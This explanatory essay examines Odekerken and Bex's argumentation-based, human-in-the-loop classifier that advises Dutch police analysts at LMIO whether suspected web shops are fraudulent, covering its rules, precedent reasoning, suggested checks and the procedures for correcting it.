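# Floris Bex and Daphne Odekerken on transparent human-in-the-loop classification of fraudulent web shops

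## What problem was the web shop classifier meant to solve?

The web shop classifier is a decision-support system that Daphne Odekerken and Floris Bex designed for the Dutch police. It takes the address of an online shop suspected of fraud and advises a police analyst, who makes the decision, whether the shop is bona fide (honest) or mala fide (set up to defraud its customers). *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, their four-page paper for the 2020 JURIX conference, proposed combining rules that establish facts about a shop with a comparison to shops that analysts had judged earlier. Odekerken was then at Utrecht University and the National Police Lab AI, and Bex was at Utrecht and at Tilburg University's institute for law, technology and society. Odekerken later worked out the theory behind the system in *Arguing with incomplete information* (2024), a doctoral thesis that Bex co-supervised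 and the police partly funded.

### The analysts' task

The intended users work at LMIO (Landelijk Meldpunt Internet Oplichting), the police's national centre for online trade fraud. LMIO began as a pilot in 2010, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A later letter, Tweede Kamer (2017), describes its task as taking in, analysing and enriching reports of fraud on trading sites, web shops and social media.

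A typical report about a web shop comes from a customer who paid and received nothing. This is weak evidence of fraud because in many cases, Odekerken and Bex write, a delivery service failed and the shop had no bad intentions. An analyst therefore has to look at the shop itself before anyone acts against it.

When LMIO decides whether a citizen's complaint amounts to fraud, it can apply article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud in terms of false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. No legal rule defines when a web shop is mala fide, as Odekerken points out, and analysts go by experience, comparing the shop with ones they have already judged. The Criminal Code does contain a separate offence of online trade fraud, article 326e, which is the subject of a chapter in a report by the justice ministry's research centre (WODC, 2025). That article sets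 out what a prosecutor must prove about a seller, but it doesn't list signs that distinguish a mala fide site from a merely careless one.

Some of the checking is routine. LMIO's team leader, Gijs van der Linden, told SIDN (2024), which runs the .nl internet domain, that detectives search police records for the address, company or person behind the shop. They then look at how long the site has existed, where it is based, whether the prices are too good to be true and whether the same owner has registered many other domain names. Software could do much of this, but other checks need a person, who may have to telephone the shop or make a payment to see where the money goes. The analyst therefore starts with incomplete information, and gathering the rest takes time.

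Time is what LMIO lacks. Police received 45,000 reports of internet fraud in 2024, more than 20,000 of them about web shops, according to Security Management's *Nepwebshop van de politie bereikt 125.000 klanten*, a trade-press article that quotes Van der Linden. The web shop figure for 2023 was 16,000. These are counts of reports, and one mala fide shop can produce many of them, so the number of shops to investigate is smaller. On the other hand, most victims stay silent. Van der Linden put the share who report at one in five. Even that may be generous: SIDN's *Tackling fake webshops* cites a Statistics Netherlands figure of a million victims of retail fraud in 2024, several times what one-in-five reporting would imply, though the statisticians may have counted a wider range of cases. Ekhart (2022), in *Taking down malicious webshops*, a Utrecht student thesis about the classifier's interface,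 wrote that LMIO could not keep up with the reports it received. (Ekhart calls the classifier WEET, for WEbsite Evaluation Tool.)

### What follows from a label

Once an analyst labels a shop mala fide, LMIO asks the companies that keep it online to take it down, so a wrong label shuts an honest business. A shop labeled bona fide can go on a list of trusted shops. The fraud intake system, a separate police tool that questions citizens who report fraud, consults this list. If the bona fide label is wrong, the system can turn away a real victim. One of Odekerken's example explanations for the system advises a citizen not to file a complaint because the shop is trusted.

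A mala fide label has more serious consequences now than when the 2020 paper appeared, at least for shops whose address ends in .nl. The police have no legal power to order SIDN to disable a domain name, and for years SIDN treated a takedown request from LMIO much like a request from anyone else. It could act only if the registrant, the person in whose name the domain is registered, had broken its terms. It therefore first asked the registrant to confirm the registration data, and could disable the name if it got no satisfactory answer within three days. Fraudsters whose data were in order, or who had used a straw man's identity, passed this check.

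SIDN then announced that from the end of November 2024 it would immediately disable any web shop that LMIO identified as fraudulent, without doing its own investigation. The arrangement started as a one-year pilot and made LMIO the first outside organisation that SIDN formally recognised as a "trusted flagger". LMIO follows a "4 eyes principle", under which a second team member reviews every case before LMIO sends a takedown request.

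SIDN investigates other reports itself before disabling a name, but no longer does so for LMIO's. According to SIDN's *Transparency Report 2025*, it received 87 ordinary takedown requests that year and, after investigating, disabled the names in 22 cases. It also checks for false positives when Netcraft, a commercial fraud-detection firm, flags a shop, which takes time. The Netcraft cases in SIDN's *5,000 reports about fake .nl webshops in 2025* stayed online for 56 hours on average, compared with 21 hours for SIDN's interventions overall. SIDN has chosen speed for LMIO's cases, reasoning that every extra hour brings more victims. As a result, the analyst and one colleague are now the last people to examine the evidence before one of these .nl shops is taken offline. SIDN's web page on fake shops still links to the arrangement, but the quarterly figures in its *Transparency Report* don't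 count the shops LMIO flagged separately, so readers can't tell how many were honest.

An owner who objects to SIDN's decision can appeal to an independent Complaints and Appeals Board. Article 21 of SIDN's *General Terms and Conditions for .nl registrants* (2023) provides for this appeal and allows SIDN to remove a name at once if it concludes that somebody is using the name unlawfully. (SIDN's announcement of the police arrangement does not name the article, but this is the one that fits.) Under SIDN's *Complaints and Appeals Regulations* (2023), the owner has thirty days to appeal and must pay a fee. The board considers whether the decision was lawful, consistent with SIDN's rules and reasonable in all the circumstances. Its ruling binds SIDN, but an owner who loses can still go to a Dutch court within six weeks. Few people use the board, which had three cases in 2025 and one in the first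 quarter of 2026, across all subjects.

This gives an honest shopkeeper fairly little protection. The board reviews SIDN's conduct, and SIDN may well have acted reasonably in trusting the police even if the police were wrong. SIDN's rules provide no way to contest the label at LMIO itself. The procedure is also slow. SIDN has thirty days to respond in writing, and the ruling ordinarily follows within six weeks of the hearing. An owner who appeals against cancellation over faulty registration data keeps the domain name in service during the appeal, but article 21 has no such provision and excludes SIDN's liability for any damage. A shop taken offline by mistake in late November could lose its December trade before the board met, so it matters a great deal that the label is right the first time.

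### Why not simply train a classifier?

The standard way to sort items into two classes is to train a machine-learning algorithm on labelled examples. Odekerken and Bex argue that a trained classifier is not enough in law enforcement, because fraudsters adapt, an analyst must stay actively involved, and the police must be able to give reasons. They acknowledge that their own design may look overly complex by comparison.

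Bex and Odekerken support the point about adaptation with a 2020 study by Thymen Wabeke and colleagues, who described a multi-year effort to detect and remove counterfeit web shops in the .nl domain. Wabeke's team built two detection systems and reported that the makers of the shops had adapted to the first. A classifier trained on older shops will miss shops that use new tricks.

Odekerken and Bex acknowledge that a model can be retrained on fresh examples, but they object to the continuous effort that frequent updates would require from an AI expert. They want a system that learns directly from the analysts' input.

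An earlier project at SIDN's research department somewhat weakens this narrower objection. SIDN Labs' *Fake web shops* (2019) describes a classifier that researchers trained on 231 shops reported by ICS, a credit card company, and then ran on every name in the .nl domain. Analysts at ICS evaluated the suspicious results. The first version found 893 fake shops, and the researchers noted that the analysts' verdicts were valuable feedback for updating the model. So analysts can teach a trained classifier too, through work they would do anyway, and much of the retraining could presumably run on a schedule.

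The harder case is a new trick that leaves no trace in any of the data the model receives. Whatever the design, somebody then has to write software to detect it. This is also true of Odekerken and Bex's system, where an analyst can record a new kind of warning sign or a newly judged shop without help, but an expert still has to build the detector for that sign and write the rules that use it. The saving in expert labour seems only partly real to me, and people must first write the whole rule set by hand.

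Because the consequences of labelling a web shop are serious, Odekerken and Bex require a person to check every piece of advice the classifier gives. They also recognise that this person may start approving the advice without properly checking it. They call this danger the "control problem", a term they take from a 2019 article by John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan. It occurs when a person hands too much responsibility to the machine and no longer notices when it is wrong. In AI safety, the same phrase usually means the problem of keeping a very capable AI system under human control.

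An overworked analyst at LMIO has good reason to accept the advice of software that is usually right without checking it, and a second reviewer who starts from the same advice may accept it for the same reason. Odekerken and Bex therefore propose that the system should point out where it may be mistaken and encourage the analyst to check there. It should also prompt the analyst for facts that only manual work can uncover, such as the destination of a payment, whenever those facts could matter.

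This does not rule out a trained model. The SIDN Labs project also had analysts between the classifier and the takedown. The objection applies to a model that returns only a label or a probability, because a probability indicates the model's confidence but not which unchecked fact might overturn the result. A designer could add that information to a trained classifier, but would have to build the feature separately.

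When analysts check a web shop manually, they already give advice that lists the factors behind their conclusion. The police use this advice to warn citizens and to support a takedown request to the registrar, the company through which the owner registered the domain name. Odekerken and Bex want the software to explain its conclusions in the same way, and note that the European Commission's expert group on AI names transparency as a key requirement for trustworthy systems. SIDN has needed less persuading since the 2024 arrangement, but the second reviewer at LMIO still needs the reasons, and so does an owner who wants to know what to contest.

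Techniques exist for explaining a trained model's output after the fact, so here too the dispute is about what kind of explanation is adequate. Odekerken prefers software that reasons roughly as the analysts do, drawing on a survey by Tim Miller, who found that probabilities and statistical relationships make for ineffective explanations. According to the thesis, the police researchers tried machine learning for the fraud intake system and abandoned it because it didn't account for information missing from a citizen's first report, its advice was hard to explain, and they had no data set with reliable labels. The shortage of labels may be less severe for web shops, where analysts had been recording verdicts with their reasons. Neither the paper nor the thesis compares a trained classifier with the proposed design on the same shops, so they don't show how much accuracy, if any, the police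 give up for explainability.

Odekerken adds a requirement that is only implicit in the 2020 paper. Because a wrong decision can do harm, the system should be cautious and must be able to withhold a recommendation when it lacks grounds for one.

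## How does the system get from a web address to advice?

Of the design's two stages, the rules come first and the comparison with earlier shops second. The rules establish a shop's factors, which are facts that count for or against it and are either present or absent. Odekerken and Bex consulted analysts to identify the factors. Their examples include the use of https, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, which is a bona fide factor, and a fake trustmark logo, which is a mala fide one. (A trustmark is a seal that a certifying company lets approved shops display.)

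### Collecting features

A scraper first downloads the shop's pages as HTML, the code from which a browser builds a page. Programs called feature extractors then search this code, and each produces a feature, a raw observation such as the presence of a trustmark logo. Some extractors also query an outside organisation, for example to check whether a trustmark company has the shop on its register.

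The software extracts some facts more reliably than others. According to *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023), it can read the number of complaints accurately from the police's own records and get a reliable answer about registration from the trustmark company. It looks for a page of terms and conditions by searching for particular links, and sometimes misses one. It can't tell whether a shop advertises a safe payment method that doesn't work, because someone has to start a payment to find out.

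### From features to factors

Whether a feature counts for or against a shop depends on other information. A trustmark logo counts for a registered shop and against an unregistered one, and it is irrelevant if the extractor has mistaken some other picture for a logo. The argumentation engine resolves such cases using a version of ASPIC+, a framework for building and comparing arguments that Henry Prakken, later one of Odekerken's supervisors, published in 2010.

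In the version of ASPIC+ that Odekerken defines, an argument is either a single observation or a rule applied to the conclusions of smaller arguments. All the rules are defeasible, which means that the conclusion normally follows from the premises but a counterargument can defeat it. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts any conclusion, final or intermediate, that the other reaches by a rule. No argument can attack an observation. An attack on an intermediate conclusion also threatens every conclusion that depends on it.

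The people who write the rules can rank one above another. An attack fails if the attacking argument's last rule ranks below the rule that produced the conclusion under attack. A successful attack is called a defeat in ASPIC+. If two rules lead to contradictory conclusions and neither ranks above the other, the arguments defeat each other.

Full ASPIC+ also has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, premises that are open to doubt, and two further types of attack. Odekerken leaves these out so that police staff with no training in logic can edit the rules without producing incoherent results. As a result, the engine treats every observation as certain, but this is less of a problem than it sounds because the observation is only that an extractor reported a logo. The engine uses a defeasible rule to infer that the site really shows one, so an analyst can contest that conclusion.

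Once it has the arguments and defeats, the engine computes the grounded extension, the most cautious of several sets of acceptable arguments that Phan Minh Dung defined in 1995. The computation goes in rounds:

1. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
2. Discard every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Accept every argument that has no defeaters left, and return to step 2. Stop when nothing changes.

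In one of Odekerken's examples, a shop has an address similar to a popular shop's, its prices are unrealistically low, and a trustmark company has registered it. A similar address suggests typosquatting (trading under a misspelling of a well-known address), and typosquatting suggests deception. Low prices also suggest deception, while registration suggests there is none. Suppose the rule about prices ranks above the rule about registration and the rules are otherwise equal.

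The engine first accepts the three observations, the argument for typosquatting and the argument from low prices to deception, because nothing defeats them. It discards the argument from registration, which the argument from low prices defeats. No other argument defeats the one from typosquatting to deception, so the engine accepts that one in the second round. A third round changes nothing. Without the priority for prices, the arguments for and against deception would have defeated each other, and the engine would have accepted neither.

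Odekerken chose the grounded extension because it is cautious: the engine accepts a statement only if every reasonable position on the evidence includes an argument for it. Listing all the arguments could be slow, since their number can grow exponentially with the size of the rule set. Odekerken proved that an algorithm can work directly on the rules instead, and that it then needs at most half as many rounds as there are rules.

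### The trustmark logo

Odekerken and Bex illustrate the engine with four rules:

- **r1:** If the trustmark company's register does not list the shop, the shop is not registered.
- **r2:** If a feature extractor finds a trustmark logo, the site shows the logo.
- **r3:** If an analyst finds no trustmark logo, the site does not show the logo.
- **r4:** If the site shows the logo and the shop is not registered, the shop uses a fake logo.

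Suppose the extractor finds a logo but the register does not list the shop. Rules r1 and r2 supply the two premises of r4, which yields the mala fide factor "fake logo". No argument contradicts any of these steps, so the engine accepts the factor.

An analyst then looks at the page and reports that the image is not a trustmark logo. Rule r3 uses this report to give an argument that the site shows no logo, which contradicts the conclusion of r2. Because r3 ranks above r2, the analyst's argument defeats the extractor's and is not itself defeated. The argument for "fake logo" depends on the extractor's argument, so it is defeated too, and the factor no longer applies.

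The ranking does not affect whether the factor is accepted in this example. If r2 and r3 were equally strong, their conclusions would cancel out, and the grounded extension would still not contain the factor. The analyst's priority matters in the reverse situation, where the extractor's failure to find a logo counts as evidence that there is none and the analyst then spots one. Because the analyst has priority, the engine takes the fake logo into account, which it would not do if the ranks were equal.

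### From factors to advice

The second stage compares the shop's factors with a case base of precedents, which are shops judged earlier and stored with their factors and labels. The method comes from legal philosophy. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, examines how a court's decision in one case can constrain later courts that face different facts. Horty's result model uses what lawyers call a fortiori reasoning, in which a precedent settles any new case that is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent.

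For a shop *s*, let M(*s*) be the set of its mala fide factors and B(*s*) the set of its bona fide factors. The case base forces *s* to be mala fide if it contains a mala fide precedent *p* such that

M(*p*) ⊆ M(*s*) and B(*s*) ⊆ B(*p*).

In words, the shop has every mala fide factor of the precedent and no bona fide factor that the precedent lacks. The mirror rule forces *s* to be bona fide if there is a bona fide precedent *p* such that

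B(*p*) ⊆ B(*s*) and M(*s*) ⊆ M(*p*).

If no precedent satisfies either condition, the advice is "undecided".

Suppose a mala fide precedent had a fake logo, took payments into a foreign bank account and used https. A new shop that also has a fake logo and a foreign bank account must be classified as mala fide too, whether or not it uses https, and any further mala fide factors strengthen the case. But if the new shop has a valid VAT number and the precedent did not, the precedent no longer determines the classification.

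Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* gives an equivalent test that makes such failures easy to see. The test uses a list of the factors that supported the precedent's outcome but are missing from the new case, plus any new factors that oppose that outcome. The precedent forces its outcome exactly when this list is empty. In the example just given, the list contains only the valid VAT number.

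The method assumes that the precedents do not contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a case base in which the plaintiff wins one case and the defendant wins a later one, even though the later case has more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant. These two precedents force opposite outcomes on a third case. Odekerken and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume consistency for web shops because the analysts control what goes into the case base.

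### Counting complaints

The 2020 paper uses only factors, which cannot express that twenty complaints are worse than two. Odekerken and colleagues replace them with dimensions, which can take several ordered values. A factor is a dimension with the values 0 and 1. For each dimension, the designers specify which values are more favourable to a shop. A new shop must then receive the same label as a precedent if its value on every dimension supports that label at least as strongly as the precedent's does.

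Their example is a made-up case base with three precedents:

| Precedent | Trustmark | Terms and conditions | Fake payment option | Complaints | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | yes | yes | yes | 10 | bona fide |
| c2 | no | no | yes | 5 | mala fide |
| c3 | no | yes | yes | 2 | mala fide |

A trustmark and a terms page count in a shop's favour, and a fake payment option and complaints count against it. If a new shop, c4, is identical to c1 except that it has 3 complaints instead of 10, it must be bona fide, because c1 was bona fide even with more complaints. The two mala fide precedents cannot force the opposite label, even though c3 had fewer complaints than c4, because c4 has a trustmark and they did not.

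If c4 had 11 complaints, it would be worse than c1 in one respect, so c1 would no longer determine its label. The advice would be undecided, even at 10,000 complaints. As long as every mala fide precedent lacks a trustmark, the system cannot label a shop with a trustmark mala fide, however many other bad signs it has. An analyst would first have to judge such a shop mala fide.

The values of a dimension do not have to form a single scale. In a later example by Odekerken, a shop with many complaints, some of them retracted, is neither better nor worse than a shop with few complaints and no retractions. Safe payment has three values in the same example. A working option is best, no option is worse, and an option that the shop displays but does not provide is worst. The team implemented a simpler version of the dimension model for the police.

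### What the design gains and what it costs

An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to assign weights to the factors. A scoring system would need a figure for how many complaints cancel out a trustmark, and any particular figure would be hard to justify to a shop owner. Here the analysts have already weighed the factors in their earlier verdicts. The system applies an earlier verdict to a new shop only if the new shop's factors support that verdict at least as strongly, and it abstains if no precedent applies. It can show the analyst the precedent it used, the factors and, on request, the arguments behind each factor.

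Because the system does not use weights, it may abstain often. A single difference in the wrong direction blocks a precedent, however trivial it is, and every factor that analysts add allows another such difference. A larger case base helps, but a system with many factors needs many precedents before it can give advice on most shops.

There is also some tension between the two stages. When the evidence for a factor is evenly balanced, the engine leaves the factor out. This is meant to be cautious, but leaving out a mala fide factor makes a shop look better, because the bona fide rule considers only the mala fide factors the engine has accepted. Prakken discusses the related question of whether the absence of a factor for one side should count as a factor for the other, and cites Horty's suggestion that this may need a separate decision for each factor. Odekerken's thesis partly solves the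 problem by treating a factor as possibly present and possibly absent if further information could still change its status.

The most obvious drawback is that writing the rules takes significant work. Odekerken and Bex acknowledge this, but think it worthwhile because the rules also provide the explanations. Many of the rules follow a template in which a feature is present if an extractor detects it or an analyst observes it, and the analyst's rule is the stronger one.

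The remaining rules are harder, judging by the fraud intake system. That system has only 43 rules, yet Odekerken reports that the police's experts struggled to say at which step a counterargument should apply. For example, the police expect a victim of fraud to have waited at least five days after the promised delivery date before filing a complaint. The experts found it hard to say whether the same condition should apply to attempted fraud, where the buyer saw through the trick and never paid. The developers eventually built a visual interface that showed the effect of adding or removing each observation, and asked the experts what they would decide given sets of example facts.

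Every factor must also point in the same direction for all shops, which is not always realistic. For example, a lack of customer reviews is suspicious for an established shop but normal for a new one. Odekerken handles this with rules in a toy example. A shop with a page on the review site Trustpilot should normally have many reviews unless it registered recently, and a lack of reviews is suspicious only when reviews are expected. The comparison stage could then use a factor that always counts against a shop. The design can therefore take context into account, but only if somebody foresees the exception and writes a rule for it.

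Dimensions make this a little easier. Prakken observes that it is often hard to say whether a particular value counts for or against an outcome. With the ordering in the 2023 paper, the designers don't have to decide whether five complaints is a lot, only that six is worse than five. Even this can mislead, since a large honest shop may well attract more complaints than a small fraudulent one.

### Copying an honest shop

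Fraudsters can imitate the visible signs of honesty, and the a fortiori rules give them two ways to benefit. The easier is to escape a mala fide label. A mala fide precedent does not bind a shop that has a bona fide factor the precedent lacked, so adding one such factor is enough to evade it, however bad the rest of the shop is. If none of the mala fide precedents used https, a fraudster could evade them all by switching it on, which costs almost nothing.

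This trick usually leads to "undecided" rather than "bona fide", so an analyst will look at the shop. If the analyst labels it mala fide, the trick stops working for later shops that are at least as bad. The strongest precedents against the trick are mala fide shops that looked good in most respects. Suppose a shop has every bona fide factor in the system and only a fake logo against it, and an analyst still labels it mala fide. From then on, the system must classify every shop with a fake logo as mala fide.

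A fraudster poses a greater danger by copying all the bona fide factors of a trusted shop. The condition B(*p*) ⊆ B(*s*) then holds, and the system will advise "bona fide" unless it finds a mala fide factor that the trusted shop lacked. It also helps the fraudster that nobody has complained about a new site yet. Odekerken and Bex cite fraudsters' ability to adapt as a reason for their design, but do not analyze this attack.

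How well the system resists copied signs of honesty depends on whether it checks them against a source that the fraudster does not control. A copied trustmark logo counts against the shop, because the trustmark's register does not list it. Copied company details can be harder to catch. In the sample advice that Odekerken and Bex print, a shop seems to be bona fide because the Chamber of Commerce number on its site exists and its VAT number is valid, but both would also be true of numbers taken from an honest company's site. A further rule could compare such a number with the registered owner of the domain, but somebody would have to write that rule and get access to the data. According to the sample advice, the conclusion would also change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which only a test payment can reveal.

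## How can the analyst check, correct or overrule the advice?

Odekerken and Bex describe a system in which the analyst reads an explanation of the advice, corrects features, adds missing factors, and labels any shop that the system leaves undecided.

### Reading and changing the advice

The 2020 paper gives a sample explanation for the shop whose Chamber of Commerce and VAT numbers make it look bona fide. The explanation includes these two factors and the earlier shop that serves as the precedent. It also suggests a test payment, because a foreign bank account would change the advice.

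The sample leaves out what the new advice would be. Under the a fortiori constraint, it would normally be "undecided", because the bona fide precedent had no foreign bank account. It would be mala fide only if the case base also contained a mala fide shop with both of the new shop's bona fide factors and nothing against it except a foreign account. An analyst deciding whether to spend time on a test payment would probably want to know which result to expect.

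The analyst can correct the software's mistake about a feature, as in the trustmark example, but only where the rules allow it. In Odekerken's later version of the trustmark rules, the analyst can overrule the software that looks for the logo. No rule lets the analyst contradict the trustmark company's register, so the analyst could not correct an out-of-date entry until somebody added such a rule.

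Sometimes the analyst disagrees because of something that is not on the system's list of factors. The analyst can then add it to the shop as a new factor, and the stored examples later help an expert build a detector for it.

Under the a fortiori constraint, a new mala fide factor immediately stops all bona fide precedents from applying to the shop, because none of them has that factor. The mala fide precedents still apply. Adding the factor can therefore change "bona fide" to "undecided" but never to "mala fide", and the analyst has to choose the label. Similarly, a new bona fide factor stops mala fide precedents from applying. Lawyers do something similar when they distinguish a case from a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference. This makes the system flexible, but it also means that an analyst can avoid any precedent by naming a new factor.

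When the analyst labels an undecided shop, the shop becomes a precedent, which cannot contradict the existing ones because none of them applied to it. One such decision can settle many later cases. In the made-up case base with three precedents, a shop with a trustmark, a terms page, a fake payment option and 11 complaints is undecided. If the analyst labels it mala fide, every shop with a fake payment option and at least 11 complaints must be mala fide from then on, since no shop can do better on trustmarks and terms pages. Labelling it bona fide has a much smaller effect, which is that shops with a trustmark and a terms page can now have 11 complaints instead of 10 and still be bona fide.

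### Which checks are worth making?

In 2023 Odekerken and colleagues worked out how the system can identify which checks could change the result of the comparison with precedents. In their model, each dimension of a new shop has a set of possible values. If the software can read a value reliably, the set contains only that value. If it found no terms page but may have missed one, the set contains both yes and no. A completion consists of one possible value for every dimension, so it describes one way the shop could turn out.

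The advice is stable if every way of filling in the missing information leads to the same result, where "undecided" also counts as a result. Otherwise, some of that information could change the advice.

Their example is a shop with no trustmark and 6 complaints. The software has found no terms page, and nobody has tested the payment option. With the same three precedents, the shop has four completions:

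| Terms page | Fake payment option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | mala fide |
| no | yes | mala fide |
| yes | no | undecided |
| no | no | undecided |

The first two results follow from precedent c3, a mala fide shop with a terms page, no trustmark, a fake payment option and only 2 complaints. The new shop is at least as bad as c3 if its payment option is fake, whether or not it has a terms page. If the option is not fake, neither mala fide precedent applies. The only bona fide precedent cannot apply either, because it had a trustmark and the new shop does not.

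The payment check is therefore worth making, unlike the terms check. If the analyst starts a payment and finds that the option is fake, the mala fide advice becomes stable. If the option turns out to be real, the result is also stable, but it is "undecided". No further check on the list would change that, so the analyst has to judge the shop.

Odekerken and colleagues define relevance in terms of the least information that would make a result stable, and prove that this is equivalent to a simpler test. Ruling out a value *v* of a dimension is relevant to a result if some completion has that result but would lose it if the dimension's value were changed to *v*. In the table, changing "fake payment option" from yes to no turns mala fide into undecided, so ruling out "no" is relevant to a mala fide result. Changing the answer about the terms page never changes the result, so ruling out an answer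 there is not relevant.

The idea of varying the facts of a case goes back to HYPO, a program about US trade secrets law that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s. It generated hypothetical variations that could help lawyers prepare for trial when they could not yet know all the facts.

Checking every completion soon becomes impractical, since six dimensions with six possible values each have 6⁶ = 46,656 completions. But if the values of every dimension form a single scale from best to worst, the system needs to examine only the best case and the worst case. If the best case is mala fide, the same precedent makes every other completion mala fide, because each is at least as bad. If the worst case is bona fide, every other completion is bona fide too. If both are undecided, so is every completion in between, because any label it had would also apply to the best or worst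 case. If the two results differ, the advice is unstable, as in the example, where the best case (a terms page and no fake option) is undecided and the worst case is mala fide.

A factor is either present or absent, so it always has one best and one worst value. Some dimensions, such as complaints that customers may have retracted, have no single scale and can have several best or worst values. For these dimensions, deciding whether a bona fide or mala fide result is stable is coNP-complete and deciding relevance is NP-complete, so no algorithm is fast on every input unless P = NP. This need not be a problem in practice. In Odekerken's example, six dimensions each have two best and two worst values, and the system needs to examine only 128 completions instead of 46,656.

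The same question arises earlier, when the system must determine whether a further observation by the analyst could change a factor. This problem is also coNP-complete. Odekerken developed a fast approximate algorithm that never labels an unstable conclusion stable, but sometimes fails to identify a stable one. The analyst then makes an unnecessary check, which is better than missing a necessary one.

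After each check, the analyst enters the finding and the system recalculates. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022), Odekerken describes this as a loop that ends when the advice is final or the analyst decides not to investigate further. The analyst is deliberately left free to ignore the suggestions, since checks take time and there are other shops to examine. But this means the suggestions do little to stop an analyst from simply approving the advice.

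A long list of suggested checks would be easier to ignore than a short one. A check counts as relevant regardless of how likely it is to change the advice or how much work it takes, though making a test payment is more work than looking for a terms page. Odekerken recognises that future applications may produce too many relevant checks, and suggests ranking them using probabilities or data from earlier sessions. The fraud intake system already handles this in a simple way, by asking the relevant question with the highest priority.

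Stable advice can also be wrong. Suppose the analyst makes the payment suggested in the sample explanation and the money goes to a Dutch account. If nothing else on the list is uncertain, the bona fide advice is now stable, even if the fraudster copied the company numbers from an honest business, because stability covers only the uncertainties the designers included. The system would then report that no further investigation is needed, though a suspicious analyst might have kept looking.

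According to Odekerken, an analyst must check each piece of advice, whether or not it is stable. The emphasis is different in the theoretical part of the thesis, where Odekerken writes that if all the facts are known and a precedent settles the label, "the decision can be taken automatically". This makes sense for the model, in which only one label is then consistent with the precedents. But in the police tool, automatic decisions would remove the person who might notice a factor that the model lacks.

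### When the analyst disagrees with a precedent

Suppose a new shop has a terms page, a fake payment option, no trustmark and 4 complaints. Precedent c3 was the same except that it had 2 complaints, so the system advises "mala fide". The analyst investigates and concludes that the shop is honest.

The analyst may not simply store the shop as a bona fide precedent. If a third shop of the same kind then came along with 3 complaints, c3 would make it mala fide and the new precedent would make it bona fide. Odekerken and colleagues therefore give the analyst four options:

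1. Leave the new shop out of the case base, for example because it is an outlier.
2. Delete every precedent that forces the opposite label, and then store the new shop if desired.
3. Correct the facts of those precedents. If c3 actually had 20 complaints, it does not apply to a shop with 4.
4. Correct the facts of the new shop. If its payment option works after all, c3 does not apply to it.

Bex and Odekerken mention that such a conflict may arise because the earlier verdict was a mistake, the new shop is unusual, or analysts have come to interpret a dimension differently. The analyst chooses between the options.

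The consistency rule can preserve an early mistake. If the analysts were wrong to label c1 bona fide in the made-up case base, the system will keep advising "bona fide" for every shop with a trustmark, a terms page and at most 10 complaints. The mistake will be noticed only if an analyst disagrees with the advice on one of these shops, despite the precedent that seems to support it. Even then, the first option leaves c1 in the case base, where it can mislead the next analyst.

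Deleting c1 may not be enough either, because analysts can also store shops whose labels followed from c1. Suppose one of these had 5 complaints and was otherwise identical to c1. Storing it has no effect while c1 is in the case base, since c1 already covers every shop it covers. If an analyst later decides that a similar shop with 8 complaints is mala fide, the second option requires deleting c1 but not the shop with 5 complaints, which does not cover a shop with 8. The mistaken verdict would then still apply to shops with up to 5 complaints.

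Odekerken concedes that consistency may be a strong assumption in general. The analysts control the case base, so they can correct a mistake once they have found it. Finding it is harder, and the system has no separate procedure for reviewing old precedents.

Another approach is to tolerate some inconsistency. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, modified a related method to handle inconsistent labels better. Their method uses precedents to justify the output of a trained classifier, so it has to work with whatever labels the training data contain. LMIO's analysts can remove inconsistencies from their own case base, but they have to resolve each conflict.

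### Precedents with missing information

An analyst may be sure of a label before knowing every fact about a shop. The model described so far requires a precedent to have one value for each dimension, so the analyst would have to investigate further or guess. A wrong guess then becomes part of the precedent. For example, the case base might record that a shop had no terms page when the software had merely failed to find it.

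*Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) allows a precedent to have several possible values for a dimension. Leaving a value open means the label holds whichever value is true. Such a precedent applies to a new shop if the shop supports the label at least as strongly as the precedent would with at least one choice of its possible values.

An analyst who has ruled out a fake payment option might label the shop with no trustmark and 6 complaints mala fide. If the analyst also records that the shop has no terms page, the precedent applies only to other shops without one. Leaving that value open broadens the precedent to include shops that do have a terms page. This is useful if the analyst has concluded that the terms page doesn't matter, but an analyst who simply didn't have time to check will create a rule that nobody intended.

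The system must also test that the new precedent would not contradict an old one. It may store a shop as mala fide only if no completion of the shop is already bona fide under the existing precedents, and vice versa. If some completions are bona fide and others are mala fide, the analyst cannot store the shop with either label until further investigation narrows the possibilities. The system can run this consistency test quickly even when the values do not form a single scale. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support*, a later journal article by Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2024), combines the test with the search for relevant checks.

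Open values would be the wrong way to deal with new factors, even though nobody checked the old shops for them. Suppose analysts begin to record copied product photos as a mala fide factor. If the old bona fide precedents leave this factor open, their label holds whether or not the photos are copied. A new shop that matched one of these precedents in other respects would then still be bona fide, and recording its copied photos would not change the result.

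Treating the factor as absent from the old precedents is safer, because a shop with copied photos then no longer matches the old bona fide precedents and goes to the analyst as undecided. The 2020 design effectively does this by storing only the factors that a shop has. This creates extra work until the analysts have judged enough shops with copied photos.

If an analyst insists on a label that conflicts with earlier decisions, Odekerken and colleagues would like an automatic procedure to revise the case base as little as possible so that the new shop fits, but they leave this for future work. The smallest revision might not be the right one, because a mistaken policy may have produced many precedents and a minimal change could leave most of them in place.

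### Who else can question a decision?

The design gives the analyst all these powers. LMIO has a second person review each case before it requests a takedown, but the design does not require a second opinion before an analyst deletes a precedent or turns an undecided shop into one. Either action can affect far more shops than a single takedown. The second reviewer would also not catch a mistaken bona fide verdict, because such a verdict doesn't lead to a takedown request.

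The shop owner has no part in the process and cannot correct a feature or supply a missing fact. Odekerken and Bex do not mention explanations for the owner. By contrast, citizens using the fraud intake system see what the software has extracted from their report and can correct it before the questions begin.

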